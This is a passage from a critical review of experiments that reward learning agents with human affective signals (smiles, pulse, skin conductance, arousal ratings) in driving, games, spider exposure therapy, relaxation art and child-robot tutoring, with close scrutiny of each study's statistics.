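Here $h(x,a)$ is the predicted smile and $w$ is its weight, which the team set to 6. Suppose the imitation policy gives driving straight a probability of 0.5 and a slight left turn 0.3, and the predicted smiles are 0.10 and 0.15, respectively. Driving straight then scores 1.1 and the left turn 1.2, so the car turns left. The car doesn't add up smiles over time or learn from a crash.

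This rule avoids the survival bonus that complicated McDuff and Kapoor's first experiment. If the smile network gave the same value in every direction, it would add the same amount to all five scores and the car would drive as before, so any improvement has to come from differences between the views.

### Smiles against pulse

The team compared this car with four others, including one that used predicted pulse amplitude in the same formula, with a weight of 2. Each car drove at 2.5 metres per second for 2,000 seconds in total, restarting from a random place after every collision. The area covered is everything within three metres of the car's path.

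| How the car steered | Seconds per episode | Area per episode (m²) | Area per second (m²) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.57 | 108 | 14.23 | 230 |
| Always straight | 8.32 | 115 | 13.86 | 206 |
| Imitation alone | 52.87 | 727 | 13.75 | 38 |
| Imitation and pulse | 87.63 | 953 | 10.87 | 23 |
| Imitation and smiles | 79.76 | 1,059 | 13.28 | 27 |

The smile car covered 46% more ground per episode than the imitation car, but only because its episodes were 51% longer; it covered slightly less ground per second. A car that sweeps a strip six metres wide at 2.5 metres per second can cover only about 15 square metres a second, and the imitation car was already close to that limit. In this experiment, the smile signal mainly helped the car drive longer without crashing, which is what the pulse signal was supposed to do.

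The two signals differ most clearly in the area covered per second. The pulse car drove for the longest time but covered only 10.87 square metres a second, so it must have spent more time on ground it had already covered. This fits the idea that a car rewarded for calm returns to places that look safe. But the team gives no error bars, and one or two long episodes of going in circles could have lowered the pulse car's average.

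The collision counts are also too small to rank smiles against pulse. If collisions are independent, the difference between 27 with smiles and 23 with pulse is only about 0.6 standard errors. The drop from 38 with imitation alone to 27 with smiles is about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance, and the drop from 38 to 23 with pulse is about 1.9.

The choice of weights may have made both signals look better than they should. The researchers chose each weight by running this same experiment with a range of values and keeping the one with the greatest coverage. When results are noisy, the best of several attempts is partly lucky, and the imitation car could not benefit from this luck because it had no weight to tune.

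### Better pictures for other tasks

Zadok and colleagues also tested whether the smile car collected more useful pictures. As each car drove, they trained a network to compress and restore the images from its camera. They then adapted that network to estimate depth, label the parts of a scene and turn sketches into images. They averaged the results over 30 trials.

The network needed about half as many episodes of pictures from the smile car as from the imitation car to reach a given error in labelling scenes. However, the smile car's episodes were about one and a half times as long, so its pictures took only about a quarter less driving time to collect.

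The smile car's pictures also led to the most realistic restored images, scoring 242.7 on a measure where lower is better. The pulse car scored 248.7 and the imitation car 275.4. The car that always drove straight crashed after eight seconds on average, yet it scored 260.9, better than the imitation car. Its many random restarts may have shown it a greater variety of places. If so, a designer could get varied pictures without any model of human feelings.

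Results from five people in one maze can show that a predictor trained on smiles can improve steering there, but not that pleasure was the reason. The researchers report no test of how well the network predicted smiles on new drives or for new drivers. The network may have learned that people smile more with open space in front of them, which a depth sensor could detect directly. A car that steered towards the longest free path would have been a useful comparison.

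### Excitement that players reported afterwards

Researchers at the University of Malta have tested excitement as a reward in video games. Their agents learn from arousal traces, which are curves that players drew themselves to show how arousing a game was from moment to moment. A reward based on these curves is therefore not physiological.

Melhart, Liapis and Yannakakis (2021) collected the traces for *The Arousal video Game AnnotatIoN (AGAIN) Dataset* by recruiting 124 people online to play nine short games. After two minutes of each game, the players watched a recording of their own session and moved a marker up or down to show how arousing each moment had been. The researchers did not record the players' pulse, skin conductance or faces.

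The traces don't measure pleasure either. According to *The Invariant Ground Truth of Affect* (2022), which uses three of the games, the instructions defined arousal as the intensity of play "no matter whether you like the game or not". But when Melhart and colleagues examined the most unusual traces, they found that most of those players had marked good and bad events instead of high and low arousal. They removed these traces from the cleaned data.

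A player's rating is also a poor guide to the player's skin conductance. For *RankTrace* (2017), Lopes, Yannakakis and Liapis had 14 people play a horror game while a wristband recorded their skin conductance. The players then watched a replay and rated their tension on the same kind of unbounded scale. Rises in the rating went with stronger brief skin responses, but the rank correlations reached only about 0.19. The average level of the rating had no significant relationship with the skin responses. The first racing agents below were rewarded for matching the average level of such a rating, so their results can't show how an agent would behave if its reward came from a sensor.

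### Agents that imitate arousal

The Malta group's method, Go-Blend, searches for good ways to play by keeping an archive of the game situations it has reached. It returns to one of them, tries a series of random actions and stores any new situation or better route to an old one. The games run identically every time, so the result is a fixed sequence of key presses rather than a policy that could handle a new track.

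In *Go-Blend Behavior and Affect* (2021), Barthet, Liapis and Yannakakis first tried rewarding an agent for matching human players' arousal in a simple game where a character runs along two lanes and dodges obstacles. The reward was a weighted sum of the game score and how closely the agent's arousal matched the players' average. The program estimated the agent's arousal by looking up what a human player had reported in a similar situation.

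Matching arousal was very easy. An agent that pressed keys at random had an average match of 0.75, close to the 0.77 of real players, but its game score was only 0.03, compared with their 0.70. The agent rewarded only for arousal had a match of 0.79 and a score of 0.25. Because the arousal reward barely separates good play from random key presses, it gives an agent very little to learn from.

The group then moved to a racing game. Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues (2022), in *Play with Emotion*, used traces from the 27 best of 108 players and estimated arousal from the five most similar moments in their recordings. The main reward was

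$$R_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-|h_i-t_i|\bigr)^2$$

where $h_i$ is the agent's estimated arousal in time window $i$ and $t_i$ is the experts' average at the same point in the race. This is a set-point reward whose set point changes over time. If the experts averaged 0.5 and the agent is at 0.7, that window earns 0.64.

One variant gave less credit when arousal differed widely across the five moments. Another gave +1 if the agent stayed within the confidence interval around the experts' average and −1 otherwise. Each agent had 90 seconds to pass 16 checkpoints, and the results are averages of three runs.

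| The agent's reward | Checkpoints passed | Possible situations reached |
|---|---|---|
| Game score | 12.33 | 71.7% |
| Highest arousal | 3.00 | 46.6% |
| Matching the experts' arousal | 11.00 | 82.3% |
| Matching, with less credit for uncertain estimates | 9.33 | 75.0% |
| Staying within the confidence interval | 8.00 | 59.7% |

The agent that sought the highest arousal failed to finish the first lap. It changed direction abruptly and spent about 60% of its time off the road. Barthet and colleagues suspect that players found their own mistakes frustrating and marked them as highly arousing, so the agent learned to repeat them. The agent that matched the experts mostly stayed on the road, and its arousal rose in the track's vertical loop, as a person would expect.

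### Does arousal help an agent explore?

*Play with Emotion* concludes that arousal improves exploration and produces better players, and presents this as support for the somatic marker hypothesis. That overstates the findings, partly because the hypothesis is about signals from the body and the study recorded none. The evidence for better exploration is also weak.

The agent that matched the experts' arousal reached more situations than the agent that played for points (82% against 72%). But the 95% confidence interval for the 82% figure is about ten percentage points either way, and the arousal-matching agent passed fewer checkpoints.

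The other evidence comes from agents that played for points but used arousal to decide where to search next. They were more likely to return to situations in which their arousal had matched the experts'. They passed 13.33 checkpoints on average, compared with 12.33 for agents that chose situations at random. The share of situations they reached was only 1.3 percentage points higher.

Both scores have a reported interval of ±0.53. Since checkpoints come in whole numbers, the three runs must have scored 13, 13 and 14 with arousal and 12, 12 and 13 without it. The usual interval for so few runs would be about ±1.4, so the two ranges overlap widely. A few more runs could show whether the one-checkpoint gain is real.

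A companion study suggests that the experts' traces were useful because of their timing. In *Generative Personas That Behave and Experience Like Humans* (2022), Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues sorted the players into four groups and trained agents to match the arousal of each. The agents scored 4.33 with the beginners' traces, 2.67 with the intermediate players', 7.00 with the advanced players' and 11.00 with the experts'. The experts finished sooner, so their traces were shorter, and the researchers attribute the better exploration to this time pressure, which a stopwatch could also supply.

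The companion study also rewarded agents for matching the players' progress through the race, with and without arousal as part of the reward. Across the four groups of players, the agents scored an average of 14.0 without arousal and 14.25 with it. Adding arousal raised the score for the beginners and intermediate players, made no difference for the advanced players and lowered it for the experts.

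The group's later work gives the strongest reason to doubt the exploration claim. In *Affectively Framework*, Barthet, Gallotta and colleagues (2024) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train agents on a platform game, a shooting game and the same racing game. Every three seconds, the agent received a reward if human players' arousal had tended to rise in similar situations. Agents trained with only this reward scored zero in all 30 test runs of all three games. They found an arousing spot near the start and stayed there.

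A real player's arousal can't keep rising forever. If an agent earned a reward for each real rise and an equal penalty for each fall, most of the rewards and penalties would cancel, much like the bonuses in potential-based shaping. Predicted rises don't have to cancel, because an agent that waits where players usually became more excited can be rewarded for the same predicted rise every three seconds.

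Combining arousal with a reward for playing well had mixed results. In the racing game, the score rose from 0.413 to 0.653, out of a maximum of 1. It fell from 0.278 to zero in the platform game and from 0.108 to 0.045 in the shooting game. The racing agent trained on both rewards had the lowest arousal of any agent in that game, so its higher score didn't come from seeking excitement. Barthet and colleagues trained only one agent for each reward, so another training run might have given a different result.

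An arousal model may be more useful for designing games than for playing them. In *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers* (2024), for instance, a program generates racetracks to produce a chosen pattern of arousal.

### What a smile adds, and what it misses

A signal of valence would help the racing agent that kept leaving the road, because nothing in its reward distinguished the thrill of the loop from the frustration of a mistake. If players smiled in the loop and frowned on the grass, an agent could seek excitement only where people enjoyed it. Zadok and colleagues' network predicted both smiles and pulse, so they could have tried something similar, but they tested the two signals only separately.

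Unfortunately, people also smile when they are frustrated. McDuff had helped to show this years before the maze experiment. *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles* (Hoque, McDuff and Picard, 2012) compared acted expressions with natural ones. According to MIT News, people filled in a long online form, pressed submit and found that their answers had disappeared. About 90% of them smiled, compared with 10% of people who were only pretending to be frustrated.

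Still images of the frustrated and delighted smiles looked much the same. The MIT Media Lab, where Hoque and Picard worked, suggests that how a smile develops over time can help tell them apart. The software in the maze experiment scored each webcam frame separately, so it discarded that information. A detector that used several seconds of video might have given the car a better signal.

People can also smile out of politeness or embarrassment, both of which depend on who else is present. A passenger may smile at a joke from the next seat or to reassure a nervous friend. The absence of a smile is even harder to interpret, because people who are bored, frightened or concentrating on a difficult turn may all have a straight face. An agent rewarded only for smiles therefore can't tell whether a road is boring or frightening its passengers.

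In the worst case, an agent could learn to seek out things that annoy people. If the drivers in the maze had smiled in exasperation whenever they hit a wall, the network would have learned to steer towards walls. The smile car didn't crash more often than the imitation car, so this probably wasn't a large problem in the maze. On a new task, a designer could check by showing people recordings of some of their smiles and asking what they were smiling about.

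## Can a system learn to bring a person's arousal to a chosen level?

A system can raise a person's arousal towards a chosen level, but the evidence that it learns to do so is weak. In the most detailed experiment, a program altered a virtual spider every 20 seconds and received a reward based on the viewer's skin conductance. It came closer to a high target than a set of fixed rules did, but the rules may have been easy to beat. A simple feedback rule, like a thermostat's, might do as well without learning.

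The agents in this section usually work from live readings, unlike the game-playing agents in the last section, which learned from recordings. They change what a person sees or hears to bring arousal to a chosen level.

### A spider built for its viewer

Exposure therapy treats a phobia by bringing patients gradually closer to the thing they fear. When a therapist treats fear of spiders in virtual reality, they have to pick a spider that is frightening enough to be useful but not overwhelming, and patients differ in what frightens them. Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger (2021), in *Arachnophobia Exposure Therapy using Experience-driven Procedural Content Generation via Reinforcement Learning (EDPCGRL)*, proposed that the therapist choose a level of anxiety and let a learning agent choose the spider. They first tried this on simulated people. They describe the experiment with real people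 in *Spiders Based on Anxiety* (2024) and, more briefly, in *Personalizing Exposure Therapy via Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

The spider has six attributes:

| Attribute | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way of moving | standing | walking | jumping |
| Amount of movement | slight | moderate | too much |
| Distance | far away | in the middle | very close |
| Size | small | medium | large |
| Hair | none | hairy | |
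| Colour | grey | red | black |

Five attributes have three possible values each and one has two, which gives 3⁵ × 2 = 486 possible spiders. Each action moves one attribute up or down by one step, so getting from the mildest spider to the most extreme takes eleven actions.

The program converts the viewer's skin conductance level to a scale from 0 to 10. Zero is the lowest level the viewer showed in a calm virtual landscape, and 10 is 20 microsiemens for everyone. For someone whose lowest level was 5 microsiemens, a target of 7 means 15.5 microsiemens. A person whose skin conductance never gets that high can't reach the target, however frightened they are.

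The reward follows a bell curve around the target. If $x$ is the current level and $x^*$ the target, the height of the curve is

$$g(x) = e^{-(x-x^*)^2/50}$$

and the reward stretches that height to run from −1 to 1:

$$r = 2\,\frac{g(x)-m}{1-m} - 1$$

Here $m$ is the height of the curve at the end of the scale farther from the target. With a target of 7, that end is 0, so $m = e^{-49/50} \approx 0.375$. A viewer at level 4 gives $g = e^{-9/50} \approx 0.835$, and the reward is 2 × 0.460 / 0.625 − 1, or about 0.47. The reward is 0.94 at level 6 and 1 at level 7. Because the curve is so flat near the target, being one level off lowers the reward by only 0.06, which gives the agent little incentive to be precise.

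The agent uses tabular Q-learning, which works like the deep Q-network in McDuff and Kapoor's cars except that it stores the estimated return of each change to each spider in a table. The agent chooses at random 5% of the time and otherwise makes the change with the highest estimate.

### Twenty-two viewers

Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues tested the agent on 22 people aged 18 to 35. They excluded anyone with a spider phobia because they are not therapists and did not want to cause harm. Each person had two 280-second sessions, one run by the agent and one by fixed rules, and half the group had the agent first. The target was 3 for the first half of each session and 7 for the second. Participants also rated their own distress from 0 to 100 throughout, and the team compared these ratings with targets of 30 and 70.

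| Outcome | Learning agent | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in skin conductance, target 3 | 3.31 | 2.63 |
| Squared error in skin conductance, target 7 | 6.82 | 22.34 |
| Squared error in rated distress, target 30 | 367 | 273 |
| Squared error in rated distress, target 70 | 891 | 1,538 |
| People with higher skin conductance at the higher target | 22 | 16 |
| People who found this session the more stressful | 19 | 2 |

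The agent typically missed the high target by 2.6 levels out of 10 (the square root of 6.82), while the rules missed it by 4.7. On average, the agent raised people's arousal from about 4 to about 6 during the second half. At the low target, the two methods did not differ reliably.

The skin conductance figures come from the same sensor that supplied the agent's reward, so they measure how well the agent moved the signal, not how anxious people were. The distress ratings are a separate check, and the agent's lead is smaller on them. It missed the high target by about 30 points, while the rules missed it by 39. Distress rose by 22 points between the halves of the agent's session and by 15 in the rule-based session, a difference that could be due to chance. The team suggests that people have trouble reporting their own state, which may be true, but the ratings have the advantage that the agent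 was never rewarded for changing them.

The agent's spiders were almost certainly more unpleasant than the rules' spiders. In the questionnaire afterwards, 19 people found the agent's spiders more stressful. Fifteen found the rules' spiders more pleasant, and 3 found the agent's more pleasant. But 17 people also found the agent's session more exciting, and excitement raises skin conductance too.

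These results do not show a benefit to patients, because the team did not test whether anyone's fear of spiders declined. The team also says that people with a phobia might behave differently, for example by looking away. A patient who looks away could produce calm readings even when the spider is at its most frightening.

### Did the agent learn, or just frighten people more?

The agent did better at the high target and, if anything, slightly worse at the low one. A program that just showed nastier spiders would produce the same pattern. Every session also began with the low target and with all six attributes at zero. The attributes could only increase from zero, so even random changes would tend to make the spider more frightening as the session went on. Habituation would have lowered arousal over the session, which is one reason the team chose this order. A session with the targets reversed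 would have shown whether the agent can calm people down, and a session of random changes would have shown how much its learning contributed.

The agent had very little time to learn, because a session has room for about 14 changes, or seven per target, while the table has 3,726 possible combinations of a spider and a change. A table also can't generalize, so if the agent learns that a small grey spider is worse when it jumps, its estimates for a large black spider don't change. If the table started empty for each participant, most of the agent's choices must have been guesses.

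The earlier simulation supports the same conclusion. The team created 100 artificial viewers whose stress was a weighted sum of the spider's six attributes, with weights based on a survey of 194 people who fear spiders. Unlike real people, each viewer always reacted the same way to the same spider. Two versions of the agent started from the mildest spider and sometimes failed to reach a target stress level between 7 and 9. When they succeeded, they still needed about 29 and 33 spiders on average, compared with about 40 when the spider was changed at random. The sessions with real people ended after far fewer spiders.

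The fixed rules may also have been a weak baseline. The team adapted them from an earlier system by Kritikos and colleagues. The rules set each attribute according to the current level minus the target, divided by 10. With the high target of 7, this number can't fall below −0.7. In the published table, the spider jumps or comes very close only when the number is below −0.7, and is large or black only when it is below −0.8. If the team applied the table as published, the rules could never have produced any of these attributes at that target.

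The rules also make the spider milder as the viewer gets closer to the target. At exactly 7, they call for a small, grey, distant spider, which seems unlikely to keep anyone's arousal at that level. The program may not have followed the table exactly, since the rules produce a jumping spider in the paper's worked example. A fairer baseline would make the spider one step scarier when arousal was too low and one step milder when it was too high.

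### Eight kinds of frightening spider

An agent needs to adapt to each person only if different spiders frighten different people. To check whether they do, Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues took the spider that produced each participant's strongest response and grouped these 22 spiders by similarity into eight clusters of one to four. Four people reacted most to something like a small, hairless red spider that jumped and moved a lot, and another four to a large, hairy grey one that jumped very close to them.

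This analysis is weak evidence that people fear different spiders, though they probably do. Nobody saw more than 28 of the 486 spiders, so each person's "most frightening" one depended on which spiders the two programs showed. Random variation in skin conductance would also have made people's peaks fall on different spiders. Of the 22 people, 19 belonged to clusters whose typical spider jumped, so jumping seems to have raised arousal in nearly everyone.

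The team also reports that participants reacted most strongly to spiders from their own cluster. This result was almost guaranteed, because the team had assigned participants to clusters by their strongest reaction. Showing the same people the same spiders on another day would test whether the pattern holds.

### Racetracks for an imaginary player

A target can also change over time. *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers* describes a racetrack generator whose target is a curve of arousal, such as a rise, a fall and another rise. The generator lays up to ten pieces of track, including bends, loops and bridges, and another program joins the ends. A simulated driver then completes three laps. The arousal signal comes from a model, not a live person. Every three seconds, the model estimates whether a player's arousal would be rising or falling, based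 on similar moments that real players of the original game had rated. The closer the estimated curve is to the target, the higher the reward.

With the generator's tracks, estimated arousal moved in the intended direction 88% of the time when the target was a steady rise, 82% for a steady fall and 75% for the changing curve. With random tracks, the figures were 72%, 66% and 57%. The generator also did somewhat better than a genetic algorithm, which makes new tracks from the best earlier ones, but the difference was reliable in only four of twelve comparisons.

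The results cast doubt on the model for one group of players, experts whose reported arousal jumped at the start of the race and then slowly declined. The generator lowered their arousal only 53% of the time, and even random tracks raised it 90% of the time, although one would expect it to be easy to lower. One likely reason is that the researchers discarded small changes before building the model. A slow decline consists of small changes, so for these players the model may have learned mostly from the sharp rise at the start.

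All the ratings came from a single track. The simulated driver accelerates constantly and runs into cars that most people would avoid. The tracks generated for rising arousal had more loops and bridges, where the driver makes more mistakes. People have not yet driven these tracks, so it is unknown whether they would find them exciting.

### Pictures and sounds for relaxation

Relaxation looks like an easier goal, since the agent only has to lower arousal. In *Bio-Aesthetic Resonance*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a virtual-reality artwork of drifting abstract shapes. An agent controls the colour strength, particle speed and sound frequency. It earns reward when the viewer's heart rate variability increases, with a bonus for keeping it high, and loses reward when skin conductance changes.

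Sixty people with mild to moderate anxiety took part. Half spent 20 minutes with the adaptive artwork and half with a recorded one. Heart rate variability rose by 28.2 with the adaptive version and 5.1 with the recording, in the units the team used. Scores on a stress questionnaire fell by 3.2 points with the adaptive version and 1.5 with the recording.

These figures are inconsistent. The paper's table shows the recording group rising by 10.1, from 128.1 to 138.2. The team gives the difference between the groups as 0.92 standard deviations, but the published averages and spreads imply more than 4. The team also describes the skin conductance term in the reward as a penalty for increases, but the formula squares the change, so it penalizes the agent as much when a viewer calms down as when one tenses up.

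Even with correct figures, participants' expectations could have affected the comparison. In a survey after the study, 87% of participants correctly guessed which version they had seen, and people who believe that an artwork is responding to their body may relax for that reason alone. A better control would replay an artwork that had adapted to somebody else. As in the spider study, the agent's reward and the main bodily outcome were the same signal.

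Guo (2020), in *Sound Relaxation*, based the reward on button presses instead of bodily signals. Listeners heard natural sounds and pressed "next" when they wanted a change. The reward grew with the time they waited, from about 0.05 for ten seconds to 0.5 for 25 seconds and 0.95 for 40. Fifteen people heard sounds chosen by the program and seven heard sounds chosen by the experimenter. Both groups reported less stress afterwards, and Guo concluded that the program had done as well as the human. With so few people, the study could have missed a considerable difference, and sitting quietly might have helped just as much.

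Guo had in mind hospital patients, who may be too ill to answer questions, which makes a bodily signal attractive. But in a study that Guo describes, people who listened to music of their choice before surgery reported less anxiety than people who heard no music, while the two groups did not differ in heart rate, blood pressure, skin conductance or stress hormones. An agent rewarded by any of those signals would not have learned that the music was helping.

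### A thermostat for arousal

Engineers have regulated temperature, speed and pressure for a long time without reinforcement learning. They measure the quantity, compare it with the set point and adjust something to shrink the gap. In 2013, Parnandi, Son and Gutierrez-Osuna, in *A Control-Theoretic Approach to Adaptive Physiological Games*, did this with a car-racing game. They counted the player's brief skin conductance responses over 30 seconds and changed the difficulty by

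$$d_t = d_{t-1} - k\,(y_t - y^*)$$

where $d_t$ is the difficulty, $y_t$ the player's response count on a scale from 0 to 1, $y^*$ the set point and $k$ the strength of the correction. Suppose $k$ is 1, the difficulty is 0.6 and the player is 0.1 above the set point. The difficulty then drops to 0.5. Because each value starts from the previous one, the game keeps getting harder until the player reaches the set point or the difficulty reaches its limit. The published spider rules lack this property. If $k$ is too large, however, the game overcorrects, and both difficulty and arousal swing up and down.

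Twenty students played a driving game, each with one kind of difficulty: a faster car, worse visibility or random jolts to the steering. They first drove at fixed levels of difficulty, which let the team measure how strongly each kind affected arousal, and speed had the strongest effect. So an engineer can use a few minutes of calibration, with no learning agent, to find out which control is worth using.

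During the adaptive races, the players' counts typically missed the set point by about 1.7 responses per half minute, a large error when the averages were between 3.2 and 4.6. The set point was each player's own average from the calibration drive, so a race at constant medium difficulty might have come as close, but the team reports no such comparison. The best support for adapting a game to the body comes from an earlier experiment by Rani and colleagues, which Parnandi and colleagues cite. Adjusting the difficulty to players' anxiety, as estimated from bodily signals, worked better than adjusting it to their scores, improving their performance and lowering their anxiety.

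A more elaborate regulator appears in Fekri Azgomi and Faghih (2022), in *Enhancement of Closed-Loop Cognitive Stress Regulation Using Supervised Control Architectures*. They treat arousal as a hidden quantity and estimate it from the timing and size of brief skin responses. In their model, arousal at the next moment is

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + s_k + u_k + \text{noise}$$

where $s_k$ is the effect of the surroundings and $u_k$ is the regulator's push. One version of the regulator chooses its pushes to minimize the sum of $Q(x_k - x^*)^2 + R u_k^2$ over time. A large $Q$ makes it accurate and a large $R$ makes it gentle. Fekri Azgomi and Faghih added a second layer that raises $Q$ when arousal is far from the target and $R$ when it is close. For a version that plans several steps ahead, this cut the average error by 20% to 23%.

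The researchers tested all this only in simulations based on recordings from six people, where the push $u_k$ is a number added to arousal. A real system would have to change arousal with music, light or a spider, without knowing in advance how the person would respond. The simulation leaves out this difficulty, which is the hardest part of the problem. The researchers plan to look for safe ways to influence a real person's arousal.

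Reinforcement learning is most useful when there are many controls and the designer doesn't know whether each one will raise or lower a given person's arousal. It adds little in the racing game, because a faster car is more arousing for nearly everyone. It is more useful for the spider, since someone may fear small quick spiders more than large slow ones. Even there, a short calibration that changed each attribute once, followed by simple feedback control, would be a natural alternative to the learning agent.

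### Is moderate arousal best?

The usual argument for a set point is the Yerkes–Dodson law, according to which people perform best at a moderate level of arousal. Their attention drifts when arousal is too low and they become distracted when it is too high, so a graph of performance against arousal looks like an upside-down U. The law is named after experiments from 1908 in which Yerkes and Dodson trained mice with electric shocks of different strengths, which is very different from measuring a person's skin conductance during a memory test.

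In *Bayesian Inference of Hidden Cognitive Performance and Arousal States*, Khazaei, Amin and colleagues (2024) looked for the Yerkes-Dodson curve in six people. The participants watched a series of letters and indicated whether each one matched the letter one or three places earlier. They each did this 704 times, with calming music of their own choice in the first session and exciting music in the second. The team estimated arousal from skin conductance, and performance from the speed and accuracy of the answers. They then fitted a parabola to the estimates and interpreted the result as support for the law. Participants also performed better with the exciting music.

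The study had six participants, and the exciting music always came second, when everyone had had more practice, so it can't settle the matter. The team also reports that its new estimate of arousal, which uses performance as well as skin conductance, agrees better with the law. This finding is partly circular because the new method assumes a parabola. The method also leaves out the term that would let the peak shift to one side, which places the best level near each person's average, so it could not have shown that someone works best when much calmer than usual.

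Even if the Yerkes-Dodson curve relating arousal to performance were well established, a designer could not use it alone to choose a target level of arousal, because the peak may differ between people and between tasks. The designer would have to find the peak by measuring performance at several levels of arousal, and a designer who can do that could usually reward performance directly. The curve also doesn't justify a target in exposure therapy, where the therapist chooses the level of arousal for the sake of treatment. A target based on the curve is most useful where failures are rare but serious. For example, when someone is watching a quiet radar screen, their attention might drift without affecting their measured performance until they miss something.

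## Can robots learn from the bodily reactions of the people beside them?

Robots can learn from the bodily reactions of the people beside them, but very few have. In the clearest case, a robot arm learned how each of six children with autism liked to play basketball, using an estimate of liking based on skin conductance, heartbeat and other signals. Later classroom robots learned from children's faces and answers instead. Factory robots that slow down for a stressed worker have mostly followed rules written by engineers. It may be more useful to let a robot observe a person's heart rate but reward it for something else, such as how well the two of them do a job.

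### Basketball with a robot

Therapists who treat children with autism watch for signs of anxiety or enjoyment and adjust the session accordingly. Those signs would be hard for a robot to read. Welch, Lahiri and Sarkar (2011), in *Affect-Sensitive Computing and Autism*, point out that some of these children smile when they are in mild pain, and that many have trouble describing their own emotions. Bodily signals don't depend on a child's facial expressions or ability to describe emotions.

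Liu, Conn and colleagues (2008), in *Online Affect Detection and Robot Behavior Adaptation*, used bodily signals to guide a robot. Six children aged 13 to 16 first solved anagrams and played the video game Pong while the difficulty changed. Sensors recorded their heart activity, circulation, skin conductance, skin temperature and muscle activity. A therapist watched and rated how much each child liked the game and how anxious and engaged the child was.

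The team then trained models to predict the therapist's ratings from the signals. According to Welch's 2009 dissertation from the same project, *Psychophysiological Analysis of Affective States in Human-Computer Interaction*, these were support vector machines, which look for the boundary that best separates one category of recordings from another. Their predictions matched the therapist's ratings 82.9% of the time. Parents and children also gave ratings, but the models were trained to predict only the therapist's.

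In the basketball game, the robot arm held the hoop and could behave in three ways. In one session, it chose among them at random, using each equally often. In the other, each child's model estimated how much the child was enjoying the game from live signals, including skin conductance, and the robot came to favour the behaviours that had led to high estimates. The estimated liking was therefore its reward. Welch and colleagues describe the learning rule only in outline.

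Liu and colleagues report that the estimates were 81.1% accurate during the game, close to their accuracy in the computer tasks. The therapist rated the children's liking higher in the adaptive session than in the random one, and the difference was highly statistically significant. The children preferred different behaviours, and for five of the six, liking differed significantly between the three behaviours.

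With only three options, a robot can learn quickly from a model that is 81% accurate. Suppose that liking has two levels and the model is right 81% of the time for each. It would then estimate "liked" 81% of the time for a behaviour the child likes and 19% of the time for one the child dislikes. The difference between these rates would equal two standard errors after about four tries of each behaviour, compared with about 40 for the risky manoeuvres on Dutch roads.

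The experiment does not show whether the robot needed the sensors. The therapist's ratings in the random session had already shown which behaviour each child preferred, so somebody could have programmed the robot to use it. Random choice is also an easy baseline to beat, since a robot that picks a child's favourite more than a third of the time should do better. The numbering of the sessions suggests that the random one came first, in which case the children may simply have grown used to the robot. Because the therapist supplied both the training labels and the final ratings, the results show that the robot learned what the therapist thought the children liked, which may be the best standard available for children who struggle to report their feelings.

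### Classroom robots that watch faces

In 2016, a team at the MIT Media Lab brought a furry robot the size of a teddy bear into three preschool classrooms for two months. It played a Spanish vocabulary game on a tablet with children aged three to five, and learned how to react when a child finished a task. Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children’s Second Language Skills*, gave it the reward

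$$r = 0.4\,\frac{v+100}{2} + 0.6\,e$$

where $v$ is the valence of the child's facial expression, from −100 to 100, and $e$ is facial engagement, from 0 to 100. Commercial software estimated both from a phone camera. A child with a valence of 20 and an engagement of 50 gave the robot a reward of 24 + 30 = 54. Skin conductance played no part.

The same two facial measures were also part of the state, along with whether the child was using the tablet and whether the last answer was right, which made 24 possible states. In each state, the robot could choose among seven reactions, such as excitement, frustration, a yawn or doing nothing.

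The team recruited 34 children but analysed only 18, nine with the learning robot and nine with a robot whose reactions followed a fixed policy. It left out seven children who had fewer than three sessions and nine who were still learning English and did not follow the robot's instructions. From the first session to the last, average valence rose by 7 points with the learning robot and fell by 18 with the fixed one, a statistically significant difference. But the 7-point rise had a standard error of 6 points, so the learning robot may only have prevented a decline.

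The robot probably couldn't control most of this reward. Because the formula halves the valence scale, a point of engagement counts three times as much as a point of valence. But when Gordon and colleagues compared the ten seconds before and after each of the robot's gestures, engagement changed reliably only after the yawn, which lowered it, while valence changed after several gestures, including nodding and a sad expression.

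The children learned some Spanish words, mostly those the game repeated most often. The team did not report whether children with the learning robot learned more than the others, so the experiment provides no evidence that children learned better when they looked happier.

A 2019 follow-up by Park, Grover and colleagues, *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, added children's learning to the reward. The same type of robot told stories to children aged four to six who were bilingual or learning English. It asked questions during the story and then invited the child to retell it. The robot learned how difficult the words and grammar should be for each child.

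Half of the robot's reward was for engagement. If the child answered a question, the robot earned 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, depending on how expressive the child's face was by that child's standards. If the child did not answer, the robot lost between 25 and 100 points, with the smallest loss when the face was most expressive. The other half was for language. The robot gained up to 100 points when the child's retelling reused a phrase with new words and harder grammar, and lost 100 when the child reused nothing.

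This design limits how much reward the robot can gain by entertaining the child. If a thrilled child answers the question but reuses none of the story, the reward is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0. If a less expressive child, whose engagement scores 50 points, reuses a difficult phrase, the reward is 75.

Park and colleagues recorded skin conductance from both wrists but kept it out of the reward and the state. They used it only to compare the groups afterwards.

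One group of the 67 children had the learning robot, another had a robot that followed a fixed series of stories, and a third had no robot. Before and after the three-month study, the children took a picture test on 25 unfamiliar words from the stories. Each question had four options, so guessing would get 25% right on average.

| Group | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| No robot | 21% | 25% |
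| Fixed series of stories | 25% | 39% |
| Stories chosen by the learning robot | 26% | 49% |

The children with the learning robot ended up knowing about two and a half more of the 25 words than those with the fixed series, a real educational gain that was also statistically significant. But the experiment can't show that the facial half of the reward helped, because a robot rewarded only for the child's language might have chosen equally good stories.

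The evidence on engagement is harder to interpret. Children with the learning robot had higher skin conductance in every phase of the session, including the opening greeting, when both robots behaved the same way. They may have been looking forward to the story, or the groups may have differed from the start. The children with the learning robot also leaned forward more often during the stories, which the team took as a sign of attention. But they leaned back more often too, so some of them may have been fidgeting.

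Both MIT teams report that their robots learned very different policies for different children, and take this as evidence of personalization. But random variation would produce similar differences. The storytelling robot had 120 combinations of state and action to learn about, and tried each fewer than four times per child on average, so two robots taught by the same child on different days might also have learned different policies.

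### Stress against speed in the factory

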